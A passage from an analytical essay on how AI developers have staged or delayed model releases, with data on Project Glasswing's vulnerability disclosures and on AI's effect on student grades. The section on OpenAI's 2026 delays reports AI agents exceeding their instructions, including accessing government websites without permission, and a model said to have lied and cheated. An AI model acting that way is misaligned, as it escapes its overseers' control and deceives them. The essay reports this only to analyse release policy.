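Little misuse could mean that the delay worked or that GPT-2 was not much use to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues found that it was still difficult to get convincing template messages out of the model consistently without a lot of human supervision. If GPT-2 was not much use to criminals, OpenAI could have released all four sizes in February and done almost no harm.

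There may also have been misuse that OpenAI couldn't see. Its monitoring was much better suited to amateurs and moderately skilled programmers, who tend to discuss their plans in public, than to criminal organisations and governments. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. Quiet forums in the summer of 2019 also didn't show what people would do with the 1.5B model, because OpenAI had not released it yet.

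In the notation from earlier, the benefit of the delay is *H*(GPT-2, February) − *H*(GPT-2, November), and nobody observed the February term for the larger models. The available evidence suggests the benefit was small. People did little visible harm with the smaller models, and readers found the largest model's text only slightly more credible than the next-largest model's. This evidence is weak, but it is more informative than the absence of a disaster after November.

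The hope that the public would become warier would have been easier to test. OpenAI could have surveyed people in February and again in November on how much they trusted unsigned text. Even a clear change would have been hard to attribute to the delay, because news coverage of GPT-2 might have made people warier even if OpenAI had released the full model immediately.

### GPT-3, DALL-E 2, Stable Diffusion and GPT-4

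For its next models, OpenAI switched from releasing larger sizes in stages to controlling who could use a model on its servers. In June 2020 it offered GPT-3 to approved customers through a programming interface, and it kept a waiting list until November 2021. A developer that hosts a model can track what customers do with it and limit how quickly they send requests. OpenAI credited progress on its safeguards when it dropped the list. By then the research collective EleutherAI had published smaller language models that anyone could download, so OpenAI's restriction limited access to GPT-3's additional abilities but not to machine-written text in general.

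DALL-E 2, which makes images from written descriptions, had a waiting list from April to late September 2022. OpenAI again said it opened access because of its own improvements, this time to its filters and its ways of detecting misuse. Developers could build DALL-E 2 into their own products from November, seven months after the hosted release.

Stability AI also planned to release Stable Diffusion in stages, but the weights leaked in August, 12 days after the hosted release. During the last weeks of DALL-E 2's waiting list, people still on it could therefore run a rival image generator on their own machines. Competition may have contributed to OpenAI's decision to drop the list, although the company did not say so. Twelve days would have been enough to fix an obvious fault in a filter, but hardly enough for outside researchers to design a study, let alone for a newspaper to change how it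 checks photographs.

GPT-4 had no public stages before its launch. OpenAI finished its initial training in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In the roughly seven months between, OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and more than 50 outside specialists looked for dangerous behaviour. The specialists used their early access to improve GPT-4, not to prepare any institution for its release.

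OpenAI did ask forecasters how the timing and publicity of the launch might speed up competition between AI developers, and they predicted that waiting another six months would slow it. Schools and courts could benefit from slower competition, but the question was about how rivals would respond, not whether those institutions were ready.

### OpenAI's delays in 2026

In early August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in its next model, Astra. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* that the company paused some work and slowed the model's development. In a later post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI said it was meanwhile securing its research systems, extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning and working on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as its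 developers and users intend.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra was its first model at the "Critical" level of its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The company launched the model as GPT-6 Astra that month with stronger safeguards. As with GPT-4, outsiders spent some of the time before the launch examining the model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, includes alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and the research organisation Apollo Research.

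On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, put it. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance that against the risk of unauthorised actions. The week before, the company had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without permission. It said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

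NPR described this as a delay, but *OpenAI scraps launch of latest model over security concerns* (Ha, 2026) and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that OpenAI had called off the launch. Later events fit a cancellation better. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, and *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) names GPT-6 Astra, not GPT-6.1, as its predecessor.

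The length of the wait depends on whether GPT-6.2 counts as a replacement for GPT-6.1. If it does, customers got an improved Astra 50 days after the announcement. Gangwar reports that OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 sometime in October, so the improved model arrived between two and a half and seven weeks later than planned. If GPT-6.1 counts as a model in its own right, the wait for it never ended. GPT-6 Astra remained available throughout, so the hold gave no relief to institutions struggling with that model.

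### What Anthropic postponed

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a delay of at least six weeks (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026), but reports differed about what was being delayed. Ortutay reported that it was training (*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). Johnson reported a six-week delay to a model's public release (*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). Nolan reported delays to both (*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026).

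The six-week delay applies to pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to gain time to better protect the model's weights against theft and improve the model's alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

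Some of the confusion arises because the essay also describes a pause in general release. Anthropic had recently stopped releasing new frontier models "until we can improve our misuse classifiers", the software that detects and blocks harmful requests. Eadicicco (2026) correctly reported this pause in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, but it has no fixed length and is separate from the six weeks. In another case, Anthropic limited its own staff's use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

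*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now also wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make later models more capable. Amodei presents this as an experiment, and the wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days he suggests for legislation. It does not ban all internal use of the model or directly affect its release date, though it might lengthen the interval between generations a little. Successive Fable models came ten to twelve weeks apart, with other Claude models in between, so two weeks would be noticeable if all progress stopped during the wait. But staff can keep working with the previous model, so the real effect is probably smaller.

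If Anthropic finishes a model and holds it for six weeks, software defenders outside the company can use it to look for flaws in their software during that time, and an exam board can test how well it answers last year's questions. If Anthropic instead starts training six weeks late, they have no new model to try during those weeks. In Toner's terms, the late start pushes back both the date when people first see the capability and the date when it becomes widely available, so the adaptation buffer between them need not get longer. A late start mainly helps institutions that are still adapting to existing models or that can prepare from a forecast.

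The eventual release may also slip by less than six weeks. Anthropic did not pause smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay" (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). The company has not given a launch date for the next model, so outsiders cannot measure the slip.

That makes it hard to answer a sceptical commenter on the LessWrong post by StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. The commenter asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished pretraining a set of models and be moving its computers to the later phases of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter replied that someone inside the company would probably expose such a pretence. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security and related work,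 which would be a lot of effort to disguise a normal schedule. The evaluators with employee-like access to Anthropic might be able to check, if that access includes the original training plans.

### Waiting for safeguards or for institutions

The table lists each case by what the developer was waiting for. For Anthropic's ongoing delays, the last column names who can use the time.

| Case | What the developer held back | Length of the wait | What it was waiting for | Who used the time |
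|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | The three larger sizes | 3, 6 and 9 months | Evidence about misuse and benefits, with a hope that the public would adapt | OpenAI, four research partners and other researchers |
| GPT-3, 2020–21 | Access without a waiting list | 17 months | Better safeguards | OpenAI, with approved customers already using the model |
| DALL-E 2, 2022 | Access without a waiting list | Almost 6 months | Better filters and misuse detection | OpenAI, with early users already making images |
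| Stable Diffusion, 2022 | Downloadable weights | 12 days, ended by a leak | The next planned stage | Little time for anyone |
| GPT-4, 2022–23 | The whole model | About 7 months | Safety training and testing | OpenAI and outside testers |
| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | The whole model | About 4 weeks from warning to launch | Safeguards against hacking | OpenAI and outside testers |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | The whole model | 50 days until GPT-6.2 Astra | Better control of unauthorised actions | OpenAI |
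| Anthropic's next model, 2026–27 | The start of pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Security of the weights and better alignment | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's new frontier models, 2026 | General release | No fixed end | Better misuse classifiers | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's future frontier models | Use in capability research | 14 days | Nothing beyond the two weeks | Anthropic |

In most of these cases the developer was waiting for its own safeguards to be ready. GPT-2 comes closest to an exception, but even then OpenAI only hoped the public would adapt. It did not make the November release depend on evidence of adaptation, such as three large social networks having tried out a detector. Outside institutions played a larger part in Project Glasswing, which gave software defenders early access to a model. They also played a larger part in OpenAI's handling of its video generator Sora and its voice-copying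 tool Voice Engine, where the company mentioned elections.

Delaying a release until safeguards are ready can still protect people outside the company. If better classifiers block requests for help with hacking, a hospital is safer even if its staff have done nothing to prepare. As with Fable 5, that benefit comes from the safeguards rather than the later release date.

Developers have practical reasons to prefer conditions about their own work. OpenAI can test its model and decide whether the result is good enough, but it can't order a court to change its filing rules, and the court may not know what to change until it has seen the model. A condition that covered every affected institution might never be met. It's easier to imagine a developer meeting a narrower one, such as giving exam boards 60 days' notice or waiting until maintainers have patched a particular list of programs.

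OpenAI has begun to discuss more directly whether the outside world is ready, at least for software. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* described a "defender's window" for strengthening protections before advanced hacking abilities become widely available. This idea is close to Toner's adaptation buffer, and it makes defenders' progress part of the reason for acting early. To make that progress a release condition, a developer would have to specify what defenders need to finish before it opens a model to everyone.

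OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October, just before the midterm elections on 3 November, but held it back and released GPT-6.2 Astra two weeks after the elections. Election officials avoided a new OpenAI model in the last weeks of the campaign, although the reason OpenAI gave for the hold concerned unauthorised actions, not voting. The safeguard condition would have allowed a mid-October launch if the company had fixed the problem in two weeks. The date it did choose was only a few weeks before many American universities hold their December exams.

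## What software defenders did with early access to a model

Project Glasswing is the best-measured case of a developer staging a release so that outsiders could prepare. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Since May, the company has published how many flaws its models found in open-source software, the freely shared code that most programs depend on, and how many of those flaws the maintainers have fixed.

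### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, and also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later described the aim as giving defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached attackers.

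On 2 June, Anthropic announced in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that about 150 more organisations would join the project, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare. On 9 June, it made Claude Fable 5 generally available and offered Mythos 5 only to approved organisations.

The first group therefore had 63 days, or a little more, since many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the launch. The second group had seven days at most. Landolt and colleagues used an industry average for fixing a single flaw that also happens to be 63 days, so an average repair would have finished in time only if it began on the first day. In their game, the best window was 168 days, which would have lasted until 22 September.

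It's debatable whether the head start ended on 9 June. Fable 5's safeguards blocked most requests that could help with hacking, so attackers didn't get the full abilities of Mythos that day. But some attackers may already have had a substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in simulated attacks, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Opens Project Glasswing to 150 More Partners*.

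Three days after the release, the US government forced Anthropic to take both new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export control directive, received on 12 June, barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using them. VPN Central's *Anthropic Blocks Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access After US Government Directive* explains that the company disabled the models for everyone because it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on AI.

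The government didn't explain its security concern in the letter. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but didn't think this justified a recall. The demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. The directive didn't cover Anthropic's older models, so Glasswing's partners should still have been able to use Mythos Preview.

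Mythos 5 was available again by 21 August, when Anthropic widened access by letting business customers use it to scan their own code through a product called Claude Security. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes but can't give the model other instructions, which makes it harder to use for an attack. This lets a developer give many more defenders a head start without giving them direct access to the model.

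### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects and published the first results on 22 May in an update also called *Project Glasswing* (2026). The model had produced 23,019 candidate flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Candidates need checking because some may be harmless or not flaws at all. Six outside security firms, with some help from Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of the candidates rated high or critical. They found that 1,587 were real, or about nine in ten, but agreed with the severity rating for only 1,094.

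By then Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. The 530 included about 175 that nobody had checked, because Anthropic sometimes sends reports straight to maintainers who ask for them. Anthropic had not yet reported another 827 confirmed flaws, so delays occurred both before and after reports reached maintainers.

The 75 patches amount to 1.2% of the 6,202 flaws that the model rated as serious, but a single patch can protect many people. One of the flaws, which the maintainers have fixed, was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. Mythos Preview built an attack that could have let someone use the flaw to set up a fake bank website that looked legitimate to visitors.

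### Why maintainers wanted fewer reports and companies moved faster

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. Many are volunteers, and they were already dealing with a flood of poor AI-written reports from other people. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. At that rate, a volunteer patching 20 of them one at a time would need 40 weeks and would miss the 90-day disclosure deadline for most of them.

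In its disclosure policy, Anthropic now tells staff to try to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it a large number of reports. But if reporting is slower, somebody else may find a flaw before Anthropic reports it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, identified 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic told them about the flaws. An attacker could have found those flaws first.

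Companies that fix their own code can avoid much of this. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Firefox is open-source too, so publishing the code doesn't in itself make repairs slow. Mozilla employs engineers who can check a flaw, write the patch and ship it without waiting for an outside volunteer.

Other companies patched more than 2,100 flaws without early access in the three weeks after Claude Security launched. These customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that was already on general release. In its May update, Anthropic attributed the difference between this figure and the 75 open-source patches largely to companies working on their own code, while most open-source fixes depend on volunteers and a formal disclosure process. The comparison is rough because Anthropic didn't say how many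 companies were involved or how serious the flaws were.

The open-source figures probably understate what Glasswing achieved overall. By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Anthropic didn't say how many flaws the partners had fixed in total, but it noted that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained more than five times as many patches as usual.

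### The dispute over how many flaws maintainers have fixed

Responding to the May figures, the security researcher Bruce Schneier (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that "almost none" of the flaws had been patched, that something about the data seemed "fishy", and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also disputed the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

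Anthropic's update gave three reasons for the low number of patches: it was still early in the 90-day disclosure period, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the system for handling reports was already overloaded. Anthropic withheld details because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That is a good reason to keep individual flaws secret, but the secrecy also makes the totals hard for outsiders to check.

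The first reason, the unfinished 90-day period, doesn't explain most of the gap between flaws reported and flaws patched. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 open-source flaws of all severities and maintainers had patched 97, according to dashboard text quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). On 2 November, the dashboard showed 629 patches in total (Anthropic, 2026). Even if all 629 were for flaws reported by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of those reports after more than five months. Some of those reports were duplicates or mistakes, so the true share could be higher.

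Vendors did much better under Project Zero's 90-day deadline, but Project Zero spread its reports over years, sent many of them to large companies, and enforced its deadline more strictly than Anthropic did. On 16 November Anthropic acknowledged that some serious flaws had passed its 90-day limit without being published, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. Stricter enforcement might have made companies fix flaws sooner, but if a volunteer had too many reports to handle, it might only have exposed users.

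Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws and attacks and may profit from publicity about gaps in other companies' figures. But the counts come from Anthropic's public ledger, which lists individual findings and their status. In early September Anthropic reported 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were in the ledger. Garrity found 202 findings marked as fixed in the ledger, while Anthropic's dashboard showed 421.

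The gap between the ledger and the dashboard had widened by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 fixes in the ledger, 15 more than in September, while the dashboard total had risen by 208 to 629. The definitions in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) don't explain the difference. Anthropic hadn't responded to a request for comment when Poireault (2026) reported VulnCheck's figures in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*.

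The ledger's count of 217 fixes is probably too low. VulnCheck separately tracked 442 entries in the main public catalogue of software flaws that it could attribute to Anthropic, about twice as many. An entry doesn't prove that a patch exists, but maintainers often publish an entry when they release a patch. The dashboard's count of 629 is therefore more plausible, although nobody outside Anthropic can confirm it. Both counts are small compared with the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by then.

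Garrity also questioned how many of the reported flaws were real and serious. Anthropic's November dashboard gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, but duplicates and real bugs that maintainers don't plan to fix count as true positives. Of the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

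Results were worse at curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Its maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, received 45 reports from Anthropic. By early November he had analysed 34 of them and found that 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor ones. Curl is one project, and many of Anthropic's recent reports had not gone through human review, so curl's error rate may not apply to the reviewed findings.

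### The slowest step

The two sets of dashboard figures are 164 days apart, long enough to estimate the pace of each stage. The May figure for confirmed flaws comes from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*.

| Open-source flaws, all severities | Total by 22 May | Total by 2 November | Average added per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 37,966 | 638 |
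| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 183 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 149 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 23 |

Claude was finding candidates about 28 times as fast as maintainers were patching flaws. At 23 patches a week, maintainers would need almost four years to deal with the 4,458 reports that had no known patch. This estimate is pessimistic because some patches go uncounted, and 3,225 of the 5,087 reports went out without independent checking and may include false alarms. Still, finding candidates twice as fast would have done little for these projects.

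A longer window would have helped only slightly more. At the same rate of patching, extending it from 63 days to 168 would have added about 340 patches, less than a tenth of the number of reports still without a patch in November.

Patching was the slowest step for these projects, so it largely determined how long they took to adapt. Mozilla, by contrast, had enough engineers to fix hundreds of flaws once it knew about them, so a model that found flaws faster also led to more repairs. Early access is most useful to an institution when the model speeds up its slowest step.

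Anthropic initially committed up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Credits can pay for finding flaws and writing patches, but not for a maintainer's wages. In August the company added a $35 million fund for open-source security, also in credits.

By October Anthropic had concluded that checking findings was a serious bottleneck too. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported that people had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities. The new service, OSS Scanner, sends findings directly to projects that sign up, without human review. Reports go out sooner, but maintainers have to check them. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) recommends the service for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious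 flaws, so it isn't designed for those furthest behind.

Another programme announced the same day addresses capacity more directly by providing on-site engineers as well as models to organisations that protect power grids, water systems and transport. Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, described this as going beyond giving defenders access.

Glasswing had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of these flaws people would have found and fixed anyway. But early access alone wasn't enough. Maintainers had thousands of reports, in many cases with months to act on them, and most of the flaws still had no known patch. An exam board or a court with too few staff could have the same problem if a developer gave it early access to a model.

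### Banks and the time it takes to install a patch

The dashboard counts a flaw as patched when the maintainers release a fix, whether or not users have installed it. Banks, for example, generally need to test a patch before installing it on the systems that handle payments, because they run long chains of in-house, commercial and open-source software, and a change to one part can disrupt others.

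Suppose that Mythos Preview found a flaw on 7 April, the maintainers patched it in two weeks, and a bank installed routine updates every 90 days. If the patch came out just after one of those updates, the bank could remain vulnerable for 104 days after the flaw was found, until about six weeks after Fable 5's release. Early access to the model wouldn't change that unless the bank also changed its schedule. In its May update, Anthropic advised organisations to test and install patches faster, and to use protections that don't depend on any one patch, such as requiring more than a password to log in.

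Installation times may be even longer. In October, the magazine that published Poireault's article cited the credit rating company Moody's as saying that exploited flaws typically take three months to patch. That is nearly a month longer than the 63 days between Glasswing's launch and Fable 5's release.

*When machines attack* (Crisanto, Currat and Yong, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, examines cyber threats from frontier models and possible policy responses in the financial sector. For timing releases, it would help to know how long banks took to install important patches before April 2026 and how long they take now, but Glasswing's published figures don't include this.

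### Whether attacks became less harmful

Patching a flaw reduces harm only if attackers would otherwise have used it. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks using two of the 442 catalogued flaws whose discovery it attributed to Anthropic, including a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost. As with GPT-2, the low number could mean that the head start worked or that attackers had little use for the flaws. VulnCheck leans towards the second. Its count leaves out flaws that aren't public yet, which may be more dangerous because many have no patch.

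Mythos Preview helped one partner bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone had broken into a customer's email account. Anthropic reported this itself, and one prevented fraud is weak evidence about the overall level of attacks. In October, when it launched the infrastructure programme, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

There seems to be no public count of attacks that would allow a proper comparison of the months before and after June 2026. The European Systemic Risk Board noted in July that data on real-world use of such models were limited (*Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, 2026). A September threat report listed on Anthropic's *Security* page covers eight months of attempts to misuse Claude, but it presents case studies and would not include attackers who used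 other models.

Even a good monthly count would be hard to interpret. Fable 5 was on general release for only three days before the suspension, and its safeguards blocked most hacking requests during that time. Other companies' models were improving over the same period. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) notes that the US and other countries had outages and cyberattacks in the autumn. Investigators would have to show that attackers used a flaw defenders could have fixed during the head start before counting any of these as a failure of it.

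Glasswing's staged expansion allows a better comparison. About 50 organisations got access in April and about 150 more could join from June, so researchers could compare how quickly the two groups fixed similar flaws and how often attackers broke into their systems in the months between. The groups weren't chosen at random, and the first included some of the world's largest technology companies, which may fix software faster and attract more attacks anyway. Researchers would therefore need records from before April to see how much each group changed, and the partners would have to share data they usually keep private.

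## Before-and-after comparisons and exam-time shutdowns in education

A university lecturer usually decides how to grade a course before term starts. Students then produce the graded work over several months, with exams at the end, and the lecturer can't change the rules until the next syllabus. Changes to a whole degree or a national exam take longer because committees, and sometimes outside accreditors, have to approve them. A model released mid-cycle can therefore reach students months or years before the rules change.

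### ChatGPT's arrival at the end of term

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, near the end of term at many universities. Chirikov (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, studied a large public university in Texas. Instructors there had published their autumn syllabuses in August, and exams ended twelve days after the release, so their first real chance to write rules about ChatGPT was the spring term.

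ChatGPT's release seems to have had little effect on that term's grades, though the timing looks terrible for take-home essays. Chirikov compared courses that set a lot of writing and coding, which ChatGPT can do, with courses that set little. If students had relied heavily on ChatGPT in those twelve days, grades in the first group should have risen relative to the second in autumn 2022, but the gap was about the same as in earlier autumns.

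Cheating on a few final essays might not show up in a whole term's average, and most students had barely heard of ChatGPT in its first two weeks. If a developer released a new model in the same week of 2026, many more students would try it right away, but most would already have a model that could write their essays.

Schools took longer to react. New York City's school system, the largest in the US, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices in January 2023, citing safety and accuracy concerns, and lifted the block on 18 May, according to Bloomberg Law's *NYC Public Schools Allow ChatGPT Use After ‘Knee-Jerk’ Ban* (2023). The schools chancellor, David Banks, explained in Chalkbeat that the city had put ChatGPT on the same restricted list as YouTube and Netflix, so schools could still ask for access.

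The district in effect gave itself a delay of about four months without help from OpenAI. Pupils could still use ChatGPT for homework at home, and the district seems to have done much of its planning after the delay. In May, Banks promised materials for staff and a shared collection of schools' findings. Klein (2023), in *180 Degree Turn*, reported that the district announced an AI Policy Lab on 4 October, ten months after ChatGPT's release. If OpenAI had waited until the summer holidays, teachers would have had some notice before the new school year, but at the same pace the district would not have announced its lab until the following spring.

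### Grades at three universities

Researchers have used records from three universities to test whether grades rose because AI was doing some of the students' work. Chirikov's study covers one in Texas. *Generative AI’s Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity* (Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, 2026) uses data from a leading Israeli university. *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University* (Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a large public university in the American Midwest.

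All three studies use a difference-in-differences design. The researchers take the change in grades after ChatGPT's release in courses where AI can do much of the work, and subtract the change over the same period in courses where it can't. The remainder is ChatGPT's effect if grades in the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

| | Texas | Israel | US Midwest |
|---|---|---|---|
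| Study | Chirikov | Hausman and colleagues | Zumel Dumlao and colleagues |
| Records in the main analysis | 507,076 enrolments in 319 courses, autumn terms 2018–2025 | About 37,000 students in 5,700 courses, 2018–19 to 2023–24 | 122,663 students in 1,391 courses, 2016–2025 |
| What makes a course exposed to AI | Share of required tasks that are writing or coding | At least 40% of the grade from take-home work and presentations, compared with at most 10% | Share of the 2019 grade that came from unsupervised work |
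| Change in grades | Up 0.12 on a four-point scale | Up 0.6 to 1.3 points out of 100 | No robust change, and probably no rise above 0.11 on a four-point scale |

Chirikov's figure compares a course made up entirely of writing and coding with one that has none. By the same comparison, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points. Writing and coding made up 24% of the tasks in the average course, which works out at about three extra A grades per hundred students. The rise was concentrated in courses where homework counted for more than 30% of the grade. If AI had mainly helped students learn, grades should also have risen in courses that relied on supervised exams.

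At the Israeli university, grades in exposed courses were already about 0.9 points higher in 2022–23, the academic year in which ChatGPT came out, and 1.3 points higher the year after. In a stricter comparison of similar courses, the first-year rise shrinks to about 0.6 points and the second-year rise is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Hausman and colleagues estimate that students who used AI in 2022–23 gained about 3.5 points. At that size of gain, a little over a quarter of students must have used it to raise the average by about 0.9 points.

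The pandemic makes these comparisons hard to interpret. Universities moved courses online in 2020, set more take-home work and probably graded more leniently, and they were still returning to normal when ChatGPT arrived. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues therefore estimate the effect under two assumptions. Let β₁ be the extra rise in grades in exposed courses from 2023 onwards, and β₂ the extra rise during 2020–22, both compared with 2016–19. If a share λ of the pandemic's effect lasted beyond 2022, the effect of ChatGPT is

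β₁ − λβ₂.

If none of it lasted (λ = 0), the estimate is indistinguishable from zero. If all of it lasted (λ = 1), the estimate is positive but small. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues draw a conclusion only when both versions agree, so they draw none here.

They also question the two earlier studies. The Israeli result disappears in the strictest comparisons, such as those limited to courses that stayed in the same group throughout. Chirikov measured exposure from autumn 2022 syllabuses, and Zumel Dumlao and colleagues found that using syllabuses from the pandemic years inflated one of their own estimates. But Chirikov got the same result after dropping autumn 2020, and again after starting the comparison in 2021.

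Researchers disagree about which work AI can do. Hausman and colleagues count presentations as exposed to AI, while Zumel Dumlao and colleagues count them as protected from it. Chirikov used oral presentations as a check on the method and found no effect on grades for them.

The estimates from the three universities are small and mostly compatible when put on a common scale. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues can rule out an average rise of half the step from B− to B or more. Hausman and colleagues consider a rise of about a point meaningful, partly because the weakest students gained the most and the chance of failing fell by 30%.

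All three universities got ChatGPT on the same day, so none of these comparisons measures the effect of the release date. A better test would compare universities with different calendars. Many in the southern hemisphere finish their academic year in November, so some had collected their last essays just before ChatGPT came out, while others were about to set theirs.

### Less time on homework, and lower scores under supervision

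Average grades can stay level while students learn less. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) studied how students worked, using ten years of records from ALEKS, an online maths platform with more than four million students a year. They compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it on screen.

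After ChatGPT's release, college students' time on word problems fell by 2.8% a quarter relative to graph problems, and was down 27% after eleven quarters. The fall was 31% for high-school students and 9% for middle-school students, with no detectable change among fifth graders. In college placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised.

Rismanchian and colleagues then looked at what students could do without AI. Many colleges let applicants practise on ALEKS and retake the placement test. Over the eleven quarters, the odds of a correct answer on a word problem, relative to graph problems, fell by 25% in supervised tests and rose by 85% in unsupervised tests. A general decline in maths skills would not explain these opposite trends.

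FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI* equates the 25% fall in odds in the supervised result with a drop from about 80% correct to about 60%. These don't match, because going from 80% to 60% cuts the odds from 4 to 1.5, a fall of more than 60%. A 25% fall in odds would lower the share correct from 80% only to 75%. The 25% estimate is also imprecise, with a margin of error running from a 2% fall to a 44% fall.

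Rismanchian and colleagues couldn't see whether students had a chatbot open, and the study-time data and the placement tests covered different students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, records of behaviour are probably more reliable here than students' own accounts. Surveys of school pupils have found little change in how many admit to cheating, and in an earlier study of 70 undergraduates, more than half of those who clearly relied on AI denied it.

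The gradual decline suggests that a short delay would have made little difference. If ChatGPT had come out six weeks later and the whole decline had started six weeks later, college students' time on word problems would have been down about 26% instead of 27% at the end of the eleven quarters. The difference would be even smaller if the decline came partly from better models and growing familiarity with AI that a later launch wouldn't have delayed.

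A single take-home exam can go wrong much faster. After a shooting at Brown University in December 2025, an economics professor named Serrano planned to hold a course's exams remotely. CTech reported that the class averaged 96 on the take-home midterm on 5 March, with 40 perfect scores. The average in previous semesters had been between 65 and 80, and Serrano thought this exam was harder. The final was supervised, and the average fell to 48, The Decoder reported. Three students who had scored 100 on the midterm got zero on the final.

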